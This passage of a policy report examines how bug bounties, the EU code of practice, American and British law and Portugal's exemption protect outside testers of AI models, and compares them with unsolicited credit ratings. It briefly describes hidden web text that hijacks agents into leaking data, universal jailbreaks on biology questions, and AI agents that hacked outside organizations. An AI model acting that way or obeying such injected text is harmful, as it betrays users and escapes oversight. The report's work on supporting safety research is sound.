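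Anthropic's record with the older standard, HackerOne's Gold Standard, suggests that a badge may not settle whether researchers are protected. Anthropic ran a separate disclosure program on HackerOne until May 2026, and the program is now closed to new reports. HackerOne lists the program as protected by the Gold Standard, but in the program's rules Anthropic (2026) reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which HackerOne tells companies not to do. In a dispute, a researcher would have had to persuade a court that the standard statement overrode Anthropic's own wording.

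### Bounties for safety flaws

Developers have been more willing to pay for particular findings than to protect testing in general. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm without being security flaws. It covers, for example, hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. It also offers possible rewards for reporting ways to evade account bans, although Southen lost three more accounts for evading a ban.

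The bounty excludes jailbreaks in general, and OpenAI's example is a prompt that makes a model use rude language. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The self-harm study would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because a finding that 7 percent of answers contain harmful advice doesn't identify a single line of code that OpenAI can correct.

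OpenAI's bounty also requires an attack on an agent to work at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but it excludes flaws that could hurt many people. For example, a malicious page that hijacks one in ten visiting agents wouldn't qualify, even though the attacker would control about 1,000 agents if 10,000 visited.

OpenAI runs private programs for the most dangerous jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all of OpenAI's five biological safety questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. The program covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

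This kind of program allows work that would otherwise be very risky for an outsider. Accepted researchers have OpenAI's permission to attack its biology safeguards, and a large reward can attract people who wouldn't work for free. The program also keeps successful prompts secret, for the good reason that someone might use them to make a weapon.

The result is only weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail, though. If a prompt had a 60 percent chance of getting an answer to each of the five questions, and the chances were independent, it would get all five answers on only about 8 percent of attempts. A model could therefore be quite unsafe on any single question and still be hard to beat under the rules. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

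Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. Those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. If OpenAI later announced that nobody had won, the participants might not be free to tell outsiders how many people had tried and for how long. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks, which pays up to $35,000, similarly tests a fixed set of harmful biological questions that the company has chosen.

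### Testing by invitation

Invited testers can do things that uninvited evaluators cannot, such as examine a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compared nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and credited OpenAI with strong external testing. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute an early version of a model. Outside organizations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own results.

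Anthropic also says it doesn't store the content of these evaluations. A developer that keeps the test questions can study them and could train a later model to do well on them. An ordinary account holder doesn't automatically get this protection. The researcher in the self-harm study might reasonably worry that the developer will fix the model's responses to the 2,000 published prompts but not to similar ones.

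Developers usually invite outside testers to do a limited task. OpenAI recruits a network of testers through an application process, then commissions particular tests from the people it selects. According to CyberScoop, some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. At one prompt a minute, a tester could enter 300 to 600 prompts by hand in that time, well short of the 2,000 in the self-harm study. OpenAI can use the network to bring in a specialist for a short task, but it isn't designed for someone who wants to choose the question and keep testing until the answer is clear.

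Researcher access programs leave more of the study design to the applicant. In 2024, OpenAI's program offered subsidized credits, while Anthropic had a limited program for early access. Applicants who never get a reply have to either keep waiting, which can delay a doctoral student by most of a year, or test without permission.

Longpre and colleagues cite the argument that a patchwork of programs can make a company look open while the main obstacles remain. The warning is fair, but it shouldn't count against the programs, because early access and private bounties let evaluators answer questions that they couldn't answer with only a safe harbor. The problem arises when a developer treats the programs as a reason not to protect evaluators outside them.

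### Verified access

Some developers relax their safeguards for people whose work they have checked. Anthropic, for instance, lets certain users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjustments. An approved security specialist can ask Claude to help find flaws in a client's software without triggering filters meant to stop criminals. A biologist who studies dangerous viruses may benefit similarly.

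This service is mainly for people who use the model as a tool, and it only partly suits evaluators. Fewer filters may help someone measure how much a model could help an attacker, but a study of what ordinary customers encounter needs the filters those customers have. If the developer relaxed its self-harm safeguards for the university researcher, the measured failure rate would not apply to the version teenagers use.

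To be verified, researchers also need credentials and must work in a field the developer has approved. An artist who suspects an image generator of copying films has nothing comparable to the client contracts that a cybersecurity company can show. A researcher interested in bias or bad medical advice may find no program to apply to.

### The reasons developers give

OpenAI gave its clearest explanation for limiting its bounties in 2023, when it left model safety out of the first one. TechTarget quotes the program's rules, which described safety problems as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Solving them often took substantial research, so OpenAI wanted people to report them separately. The 2026 bounty's requirement for discrete remediation steps reflects the same reasoning. Google made a similar argument in October 2025, when it called a bounty the wrong format for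 problems with content.

These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. A company that offered even $100 for each prompt that made a chatbot say something rude could receive thousands of reports and learn nothing new from them. But a safe harbor doesn't oblige a developer to pay for a report or fix the problem. A flaw being hard to fix is no reason to let the company sue the person who measured it or close their account.

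Anthropic says it asks to coordinate publication to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. It gives no comparable reason in its disclosure policy for excluding model testing from its legal promise, and in its bounty rules it says only that the program focuses on infrastructure and code. The company may share the worries about misuse and copying that make other developers cautious, but it doesn't explain in either document why narrower conditions couldn't address them.

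Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the company's disclosure policy, bounties and address for safety reports among the ways it hears from outsiders. Those channels can help a company learn about a flaw even if it promises the finder nothing. This probably makes a general safe harbor seem less urgent to the company, since it already gets many of the benefits of outside testing. The researchers who lose out are those who keep quiet or never start testing, and the company has no reports from them to count.

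## Have governments protected uninvited evaluators?

Governments have protected evaluators chosen by a developer or an official much more than uninvited ones. The European Union's code of practice forbids AI developers from retaliating against outside evaluators, but the developers select those evaluators. Portugal protects uninvited security researchers from prosecution, but its exemption probably doesn't cover someone who tests a chatbot for bad advice. No law in Europe or the United States appears to give outsiders the right to test a closed chatbot without losing their account.

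### The European ban on retaliation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to those models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on outside evaluators.

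Developers that sign agree to give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its chain of thought if there is one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. With that access, an evaluator could often tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, which an ordinary account holder can't do. Developers may not train their models on the tests without the evaluators' permission.

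The code also promises that developers will take no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
- They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
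- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
- They don't use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed beforehand doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the developer's public disclosure procedure, which can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

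The code covers both halves of the 2024 safe harbor proposal, and some of its terms are better for evaluators. Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days. By using the word "intentionally", the code protects someone who crashes a service by accident. It also doesn't give the developer sole discretion over whether an evaluator has met the conditions, though it doesn't name anyone else to decide.

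The code doesn't define technical retaliation. Closing an account because of a critical paper would surely count. An automatic suspension triggered by the test prompts probably counts too, because the promise covers anything done "as a consequence of their testing". A researcher who lost an account could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but probably couldn't sue the developer for breaking the promise, because the code isn't a contract with the evaluator.

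### Who counts as an external evaluator?

The code defines "independent external" evaluators as people or organizations that don't depend on the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. A university researcher who has never contacted the company could fit that description. But the promise refers to "the independent external evaluators" and what they do with "their access", and it comes just after a paragraph in which developers publish criteria and assess applications. It therefore seems to protect only evaluators whom the developer has admitted.

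An uninvited tester could argue for a broader reading of the code. Developers that sign it agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it lists community-driven evaluations among the ways to monitor a model after release. A sympathetic official might accept that argument, but it would be unwise to start a study that depended on it.

Industry had resisted open access while the code was being drafted. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to a draft under which developers were expected to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, saying this went far beyond the current practice of admitting select assessors under strict conditions. The final code provides for "adequate" access and lets developers select the evaluators, which is close to the submission's position.

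The code also covers a narrow range of risks. Developers must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for others, and the code gives public mental health as an example. The self-harm study probably still doesn't qualify, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker chatbots can also give a teenager dangerous advice. Developers also don't have to provide access to a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe.

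A separate rule requires developers to include outside evaluation in the full risk assessment they carry out before release, but these evaluators are invited by the developer. Developers can go without outside evaluation if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators. To qualify, evaluators need secure systems, expertise in the risk and, if they see confidential information, an agreement to protect it.

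The AI Office is now working out who counts as a qualified evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organizations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would be scored on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. This could stop a developer from passing off a friendly contractor as an independent evaluator. But the system addresses whose results count as evidence of compliance, and would not protect a low-scoring outsider who tests a model anyway.

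### Signatures and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it hasn't made the code's promise not to retaliate.

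The European Commission could not enforce these obligations until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require corrective action, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It still describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

The European Commission used its new powers within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in late August that it had formally requested information from some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Companies must answer, and they can eventually be fined up to 3 percent of annual turnover for breaking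 the Act.

In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen saying the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents. In late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

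These requests show that the Commission takes outside evaluation seriously. None of the public accounts mentions a complaint about retaliation, so it isn't clear how the AI Office would handle one. A company could be fined only for breaching the Act itself, since following the code is only one way to comply with it. Retaliating against an evaluator would mainly weaken a company's claim that following the code proves it complies.

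### A regulator as gatekeeper

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal route to data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

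This procedure protects researchers whom the company didn't choose and may not want. Under it, Facebook could not have refused New York University's political ads project just because it disliked the research. But researchers still need someone's approval, and people without an institution can't get it.

Article 40 also lets researchers at nonprofits use a platform's publicly visible data without going through the regulator's vetting. The Commission enforced this rule in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million partly because X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. No American agency has treated a contractual ban on AI testing as a violation of the law.

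An equivalent rule for chatbots would have to go further than Article 40, which provides access to existing data. An evaluator has to make the model produce new answers, and a chatbot's conversations aren't public. Article 40 also covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, so its use for AI depends on whether a chatbot, or its web search, is designated.

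### What American states have done

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use any, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had stressed the value of independent assessors.

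SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. It also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An uninvited tester could use that channel to report a serious enough finding, but the law wouldn't stop the developer from closing the tester's account afterward. A chatbot's failure rate on self-harm questions almost certainly isn't a critical safety incident, since the law deals with catastrophes and the loss of control over models.

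New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, it does not restrict what developers can do to outside researchers.

Washington State has protected some uninvited research since 2016, though legislators didn't have AI in mind. Its computer crime law excludes "white hat security research" from the definition of access without authorization. Much like the Justice Department's charging policy, the exclusion covers good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" but not testing for bias or bad advice. But because the exclusion is in the statute, a prosecutor can't drop it when priorities change.

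### Proposals in Congress

Federal bills would mostly protect people other than uninvited evaluators, or research on subjects other than AI. The safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act was written for research on social media and probably doesn't reach AI services. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect whistleblowers who work for AI companies as employees or contractors, but not a customer who discovers the same danger.

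In the defense budget law for 2024, Congress also told the Pentagon to develop a bug bounty for AI models that it was integrating into its operations, but only for security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment that would have added "unsafe model behaviors" and required the Pentagon's contracts to allow participation in the program. A company that wanted the government's business would then have had to consent to outside testing. The amendment would have helped only with models the Pentagon was using, however, and a bounty's rules could still have limited who took part.

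Researchers may also face liability for sharing what they find. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, noted in 2024 that a 2015 law broadly shielded organizations from liability when they shared information for cybersecurity purposes. No similar protection clearly covers groups that share evidence of discrimination or inaccuracy.

The 2026 proposals mainly concern evaluators whom developers or the government would bring in. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The lack of a licensing requirement would help small organizations enter the field, but researchers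 would still need accounts from the developer, and the published description of the bill includes no limit on closing those accounts.

The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Broad wording could override a safe harbor that a state later passed for uninvited evaluators.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. These evaluators could learn far more about an unreleased model than any customer could, and a legal mandate would make them harder for laboratories to refuse. The outline doesn't mention protection for people who test released models uninvited, even though Anthropic could offer it in its own terms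 without waiting for Congress.

A policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026 comes closer by proposing a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators and neutrally assign auditors. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, but evaluators would still need the clearinghouse's approval.

### Britain's narrow defense

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and has no defense for research. In February 2025, two members of the House of Lords proposed adding one and the government opposed it, according to Computing's *Government rejects latest bid to reform UK's outdated Computer Misuse Act*. That December, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a "statutory defence" for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", Computer Weekly reported.

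Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 a shadow minister proposed a clause that would have required the government to review the need for a defense within a year of the bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The King's Speech in May included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a planned National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which campaigns for the reform, called this a "genuine turning point" in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, and said the test was whether the bill delivered a "clear, workable" defense for good-faith research.

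People briefed on the UK's plans to reform its cybercrime law doubt that the reform will protect uninvited evaluators. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a defense that covers only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they couldn't confirm that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals, hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, and do the work themselves. About 300 people have that accreditation, or 0.4 percent of the country's cybersecurity workforce.

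Even someone with the accreditation would struggle to use this defense for testing AI, because sending prompts to a chatbot is not scanning in the usual sense. If the defense did apply, the researcher would have to stop at the first harmful answer. For a chatbot that gave harmful advice 7 percent of the time, that would come after about 14 prompts on average, too few to estimate the failure rate. Researchers also complained that the plans ignore AI agents, which increasingly do security testing on their own.

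The government may still widen the defense before it becomes law. The Home Office told The Record that it was refining the proposal and wanted to balance legitimate research with national security.

### Portugal's exemption

Portugal's reform is broader and already in force. Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025, added an exemption to the country's cybercrime law for acts in the public interest of cybersecurity. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains that the decree implements an EU directive on network security and also protects people who find vulnerabilities in good faith. The decree took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Santos (2026), in *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*.

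Portugal's exemption for security researchers covers some acts that would otherwise count as illegal access or interception of data. Researchers must aim solely to find flaws they didn't create, and must improve security through proper disclosure (Cybersecurity Help, *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*). They also must not seek economic advantage or violate personal data protections (Infosecurity Magazine, *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*).

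Portugal's conditions mostly concern what researchers do and why, while the British plan also depends on their nationality and accreditation. Portugal doesn't require an invitation from the system's owner, so it protects uninvited security researchers, whom most other measures leave out.

The exemption probably doesn't cover most AI flaws, though. A prompt that makes an AI agent leak another customer's email exposes a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but bias and dangerous advice are probably left out, as they are under the Justice Department's policy. The exemption also removes only criminal liability, so a developer can still close an account or sue for breach of contract.

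Not all other European countries have gone as far. The Record's industry sources count Germany among the countries with less restrictive laws than Britain's, but German researchers are not satisfied. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), a white paper published by the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) in August 2026, covers trade secret and copyright law as well as the criminal provisions. Changing the criminal law alone would leave researchers exposed to trade secret and copyright claims. The society also wants better treatment of volunteer security researchers, as it says in *Zeit zu handeln*.

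| Measure | Does it protect someone the developer didn't choose? | Does it cover flaws beyond security? | Does it keep the account open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably not | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, for admitted evaluators |
| Article 40 | Yes; a regulator vets most of them | Yes, on large platforms | No; it gives access to data |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No research protection | No |
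| Washington State's exclusion | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline | No protection described | No protection described | No protection described |
| British proposal | Only about 300 accredited people | No | No |
| Portugal's exemption | Yes | Probably not | No |

### Is a statute better than a promise?

Unlike a company's promise, a statute binds prosecutors, and the company can't withdraw it after reading an embarrassing report. The Record describes a British researcher who told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can build a business, buy insurance or instruct colleagues based on such an assurance. American researchers are in a similar position when they rely on the Justice Department's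 charging policy.

A statute also covers companies that would never offer a safe harbor voluntarily. Klyman and colleagues found that some companies supported a safe harbor, but many legal teams were wary of offering one unless the law required it. Their caution is understandable, because company lawyers get much more blame when a study goes badly than credit when it goes well.

The main practical objection to legislation is that it is slow. Aaron's Law, a bill introduced in Congress in 2013, would have stopped treating breaches of terms of service as crimes under the CFAA, but it never passed. Researchers got much of the same protection only in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*. Geiger and Chopra say that the existing safe harbors for security research took several years of persistent advocacy. OpenAI, by contrast, widened its own safe harbor after reading a draft of an academic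 paper.

Good faith is also hard to define in advance, so legislators are tempted to require a credential instead. The British plan requires accreditation, and Article 40 mostly requires affiliation with a research organization. Both requirements are easy to check, but neither would have covered Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, warned that such rules "criminalise the individual, not the act". Rules about conduct are fairer but less predictable, because a researcher may not know whether they complied until a court decides.

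Britain's government reportedly worries that a broad defense would also protect criminals. Industry sources told The Record that none of the countries with looser laws has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. That is somewhat reassuring, but the sources want the reform, and their claim concerns ordinary hacking. With AI, the dangerous output can itself be the harm, and someone caught with instructions for a weapon could claim to have been testing the model. A duty to report findings promptly, like Portugal's disclosure condition, would make that excuse much harder to sustain, because a person who kept the instructions for six months and told nobody would have breached the duty.

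An anti-hacking statute would also not stop developers from closing an evaluator's account, which is their quickest way to block testing. A law meant to protect evaluators would have to limit account closures and contract terms directly, as the EU has done for public data on social media. The code of practice already contains most of the language for this. The simplest change would extend its ban on retaliation to cover anyone who meets the five conditions while testing a released model from an ordinary account, whether or not the developer chose them. Developers could still reserve versions with fewer safeguards for evaluators they have vetted.

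## What does the history of unsolicited credit ratings suggest?

Credit rating agencies have long published opinions about borrowers who didn't ask for them, and American courts have usually protected those opinions as free speech. An uninvited AI evaluator could expect similar protection for a published report. But a rating agency can work from financial statements that the borrower has to publish anyway, while an evaluator needs the developer's servers to answer every prompt. Speech law doesn't stop the developer from closing the evaluator's account.

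### Who pays for a rating, and why some come uninvited

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters* defines a credit rating as an assessment of a company's creditworthiness, or how likely it is to repay its debt. Agencies also rate cities, school districts and national governments. A company or government body that sells bonds is called an issuer. Moody's, the oldest agency, has rated bonds since 1909, according to McDaniel (2005), one of its executives. Its scale has 21 notches. The top ten are investment grade, and the other eleven are commonly called junk. Issuers with lower ratings generally pay more interest, and some investors may not buy junk bonds at all.

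Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' publications, but since the 1970s issuers have paid for most of them, which gives agencies a reason to please the issuers they rate. In 2004 Moody's charged companies between $50,000 and $300,000 for a rating, according to a Washington Post article by Alec Klein reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-465*. *Remarks Before the SEC Open Meeting* (Sirri, 2007) lists payment by issuers among the conflicts of interest that agencies must disclose and manage. Sirri was a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

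An unsolicited rating is a credit rating that the issuer did not request or pay for. An agency may publish one because investors hold the issuer's older bonds, because it wants to establish itself in a new industry, or because it hopes the issuer will start paying. Standard & Poor's (S&P) told Klein that it rarely issued unsolicited ratings, and generally only for companies borrowing more than $50 million. It said it considered rating offerings of that size a public service.

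Credit rating agencies can issue unsolicited ratings because companies that sell securities to the American public must publish audited accounts. Anyone can read these accounts without the company's knowledge and publish an opinion about them without its permission. Disclosure rules for cities and school districts are looser, and the best-known court case about an unsolicited rating involved a school district.

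### The Jefferson County bonds

In 1993 the Jefferson County School District in Colorado decided to replace some of its debt with new bonds at lower interest rates. It had used Moody's before, but this time it hired two other agencies to rate the bonds. The district did not pay Moody's or send it current financial information.

The sale began on October 20, and the district soon had orders for nearly all the bonds. Less than two hours later, Moody's published a comment on its electronic news service. Moody's acknowledged that nobody had asked it to rate the bonds, but said it would do so after the sale. It called the outlook for the district's debt "negative", partly because the state had underfunded schools and partly because of Amendment 1, a recent change to Colorado's constitution that required voters to approve certain tax increases. Dow Jones reported the negative outlook to its own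 subscribers within minutes. According to the district, orders stopped, several buyers canceled, and it had to offer a higher interest rate, which cost it $769,000.

The district sued, accusing Moody's of punishing it for hiring competitors. It also said that the latest financial information it had sent Moody's was more than a year old. Moody's replied that it already rated the district's older debt and owed the holders of that debt an analysis, as Education Week (1996) reported. Both accounts could be true, because an agency can have a good reason to comment and still choose the most damaging moment. But a warning is also most useful to buyers in the middle of a sale.

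A trial court dismissed the suit, and the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and nearby states, agreed. Because there had been no trial, the judges had to assume that the district's allegations were true, including the loss and the motive. Judge Henry (1999) explained in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* that the First Amendment protects an opinion on a matter of public concern unless it states or implies a fact that someone could prove false. "Negative outlook" and "ongoing financial pressures" were too vague to prove false. Honest analysts could disagree about how much weight to give the tax amendment and rising property values.

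The district did not dispute the two specific problems Moody's had cited. It argued that Moody's had implied its opinion was based on current information, but the district couldn't point to any outdated fact that a reader would have taken from the comment.

The district also argued that it was suing over conduct, because Moody's timed negative comments to hurt issuers that hired someone else. Henry answered that speech stays protected even when the speaker acts out of ill will. Otherwise a jury could punish an honest opinion because it disliked the speaker's motive. He rejected the antitrust claims for a similar reason, since Moody's had allegedly restrained trade only by publishing the comment.

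Henry warned that calling a statement an opinion would not excuse an agency if the statement had "materially false components". He compared Moody's to a lawyer who sells opinions about who owns a property.

The dispute coincided with a federal antitrust investigation (Walsh, 1996). The Justice Department took no action over the ratings, but Moody's paid a $195,000 fine in 2001 for destroying documents during the inquiry.

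### How far the protection extends

Courts have also protected ratings that issuers paid for. The software company Compuware paid Moody's $225,000 for its first ratings. In August 2002 Moody's lowered them by two notches, to the highest level of junk, largely because Compuware was suing IBM, one of its most important customers and partners. Compuware then sued Moody's for defamation and breach of contract.

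The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Moody's. Judge Batchelder (2007), in *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc*, held that Compuware had to prove "actual malice", meaning that Moody's knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. She applied the same standard to the contract claim because it was, in substance, a complaint about harm to Compuware's reputation.

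Batchelder kept this second holding narrow. The contract was only about publishing an opinion, and Compuware relied on a vague, implied duty to do the work carefully. The result could have been different if Moody's had broken an express term, or if the contract had required something other than publication. Even so, one of the three judges dissented on the contract claim, calling it unwarranted to extend free-speech rules to contracts.

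*Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* set another limit. Investors whose notes had lost most of their value accused Moody's and S&P of giving the notes misleadingly high ratings. Judge Scheindlin (2009) dismissed most of the claims against the agencies but let the fraud claim proceed. She did not consider the ratings matters of public concern because the agencies had given them to a "select" group of investors, according to Reuters' *Ruling* (2009). Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm, reports that the parties settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning on this point.

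Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after many highly rated mortgage securities had failed. In findings printed in the U.S. Code, it called the agencies' work "fundamentally commercial in character" and said they should face the same liability as auditors and securities analysts. According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, one change lets investors sue agencies under securities law on the same terms as accounting firms, and another exposes an agency to liability as an expert if it lets an issuer include its rating in the documents filed for a public sale. The SEC weakened the second change by allowing issuers of loan-backed securities to leave ratings out of those documents.

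The *Abu Dhabi* ruling and Dodd-Frank mainly help investors who relied on a rating that was too high. They do much less for an issuer that thinks its rating is too low, and an AI developer that objects to an unflattering evaluation is in the issuer's position.

### Refusing to cooperate

An issuer can't stop an unsolicited rating, but it can refuse to meet the analysts or show them private information. Suppose a company has to repay $500 million next year and its accounts show $300 million in cash. It has also agreed to sell a factory for $400 million but hasn't announced the deal. An agency that knows about the sale sees $200 million to spare, while one that doesn't sees a $200 million shortfall. If the private information is bad news, the agency that lacks it will rate the company too highly.

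An issuer's refusal to cooperate makes an unsolicited rating less reliable but doesn't prevent it. The *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2004), published by IOSCO, an international association of securities regulators, advised agencies to consider before rating an issuer whether they would have enough information.

However, access to private information doesn't guarantee an accurate rating. The agencies rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy in 2001. They often had inside information about companies whose collapse they failed to predict, and they blamed fraud that they said they couldn't detect.

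Studies have generally found that unsolicited ratings are lower than paid ones for similar issuers. This could be because rating agencies lack information about issuers that don't pay, punish them for not paying, or are generous to those that do.

### Moody's and Hannover Re

Hannover Re is a German reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. In mid-1998 Moody's wrote that it would rate Hannover's finances for free and hoped the company would one day be willing to pay. Hannover already paid S&P and A.M. Best for ratings and saw no value in a third. Herbert Haas, its chief financial officer at the time, recalled that a Moody's official told him paying "could have a positive impact" on the rating, and that his first thought was that this was "pure blackmail".

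Moody's published its first rating within weeks, one notch below S&P's, and didn't say in the press release that Hannover had not taken part. Moody's lowered the rating by one notch around the start of 2001 and by two more late that year, while still trying to sell Hannover its services. In March 2003, Moody's lowered the rating on Hannover's debt another two notches, to junk. Hannover's shares fell 10 percent, and the company lost about $175 million in market value within hours. S&P and A.M. Best, which had seen Hannover's confidential data, continued to rate it highly.

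Moody's based the last downgrade on concerns about Hannover's debt and its large "reinsurance recoverables", the money that other insurers owed it for sharing its risks. Hannover replied that these posed no significant risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Responds to Downgrade by Moody's* (2003). An analyst at the bank UBS saw no new public information that could justify cutting the debt rating by three notches.

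This evidence suggests extortion but doesn't prove it. Most of it comes from Hannover's executives and from competitors of Moody's, and Moody's declined to discuss Hannover with Klein. The first rating is hard to explain as punishment, because it was high even though Hannover had already refused to pay. Hannover went on to pay its debts, but so do most companies with junk ratings in any given year. Moody's may have been wrong because it lacked the information the other agencies had.

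However, Hannover had good reason to feel threatened, whatever Moody's intended. W. Bruce Jones, who had worked on Moody's European expansion before joining a small rival, said of Moody's letters to companies there that "the implied threat was there". Northern Trust, a Chicago bank, told the SEC that it had sometimes paid agencies for ratings it never requested, to keep their goodwill.

The practice may therefore have been more common than one would infer from the share of ratings recorded as unsolicited. Moody's estimated in 2004 that fewer than 1 percent of its ratings were unsolicited, but bankers and corporate officials told Klein that companies usually paid once an agency approached them. If an agency writes to 100 companies and 95 give in and pay, it will record 95 ordinary customers and five unsolicited ratings.

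### The rules on unsolicited ratings

Complaints like Hannover's led regulators to write rules for the agencies instead of giving issuers a veto. IOSCO's code, published in December 2004, tells agencies to identify unsolicited ratings and disclose whether the issuer took part. It also says that a rating should not depend on any existing or potential business relationship between the agency and the issuer. Moody's had begun to identify its unsolicited ratings publicly that October. Fitch, the third large agency, objected that a disclosure requirement would interfere with its editorial process.

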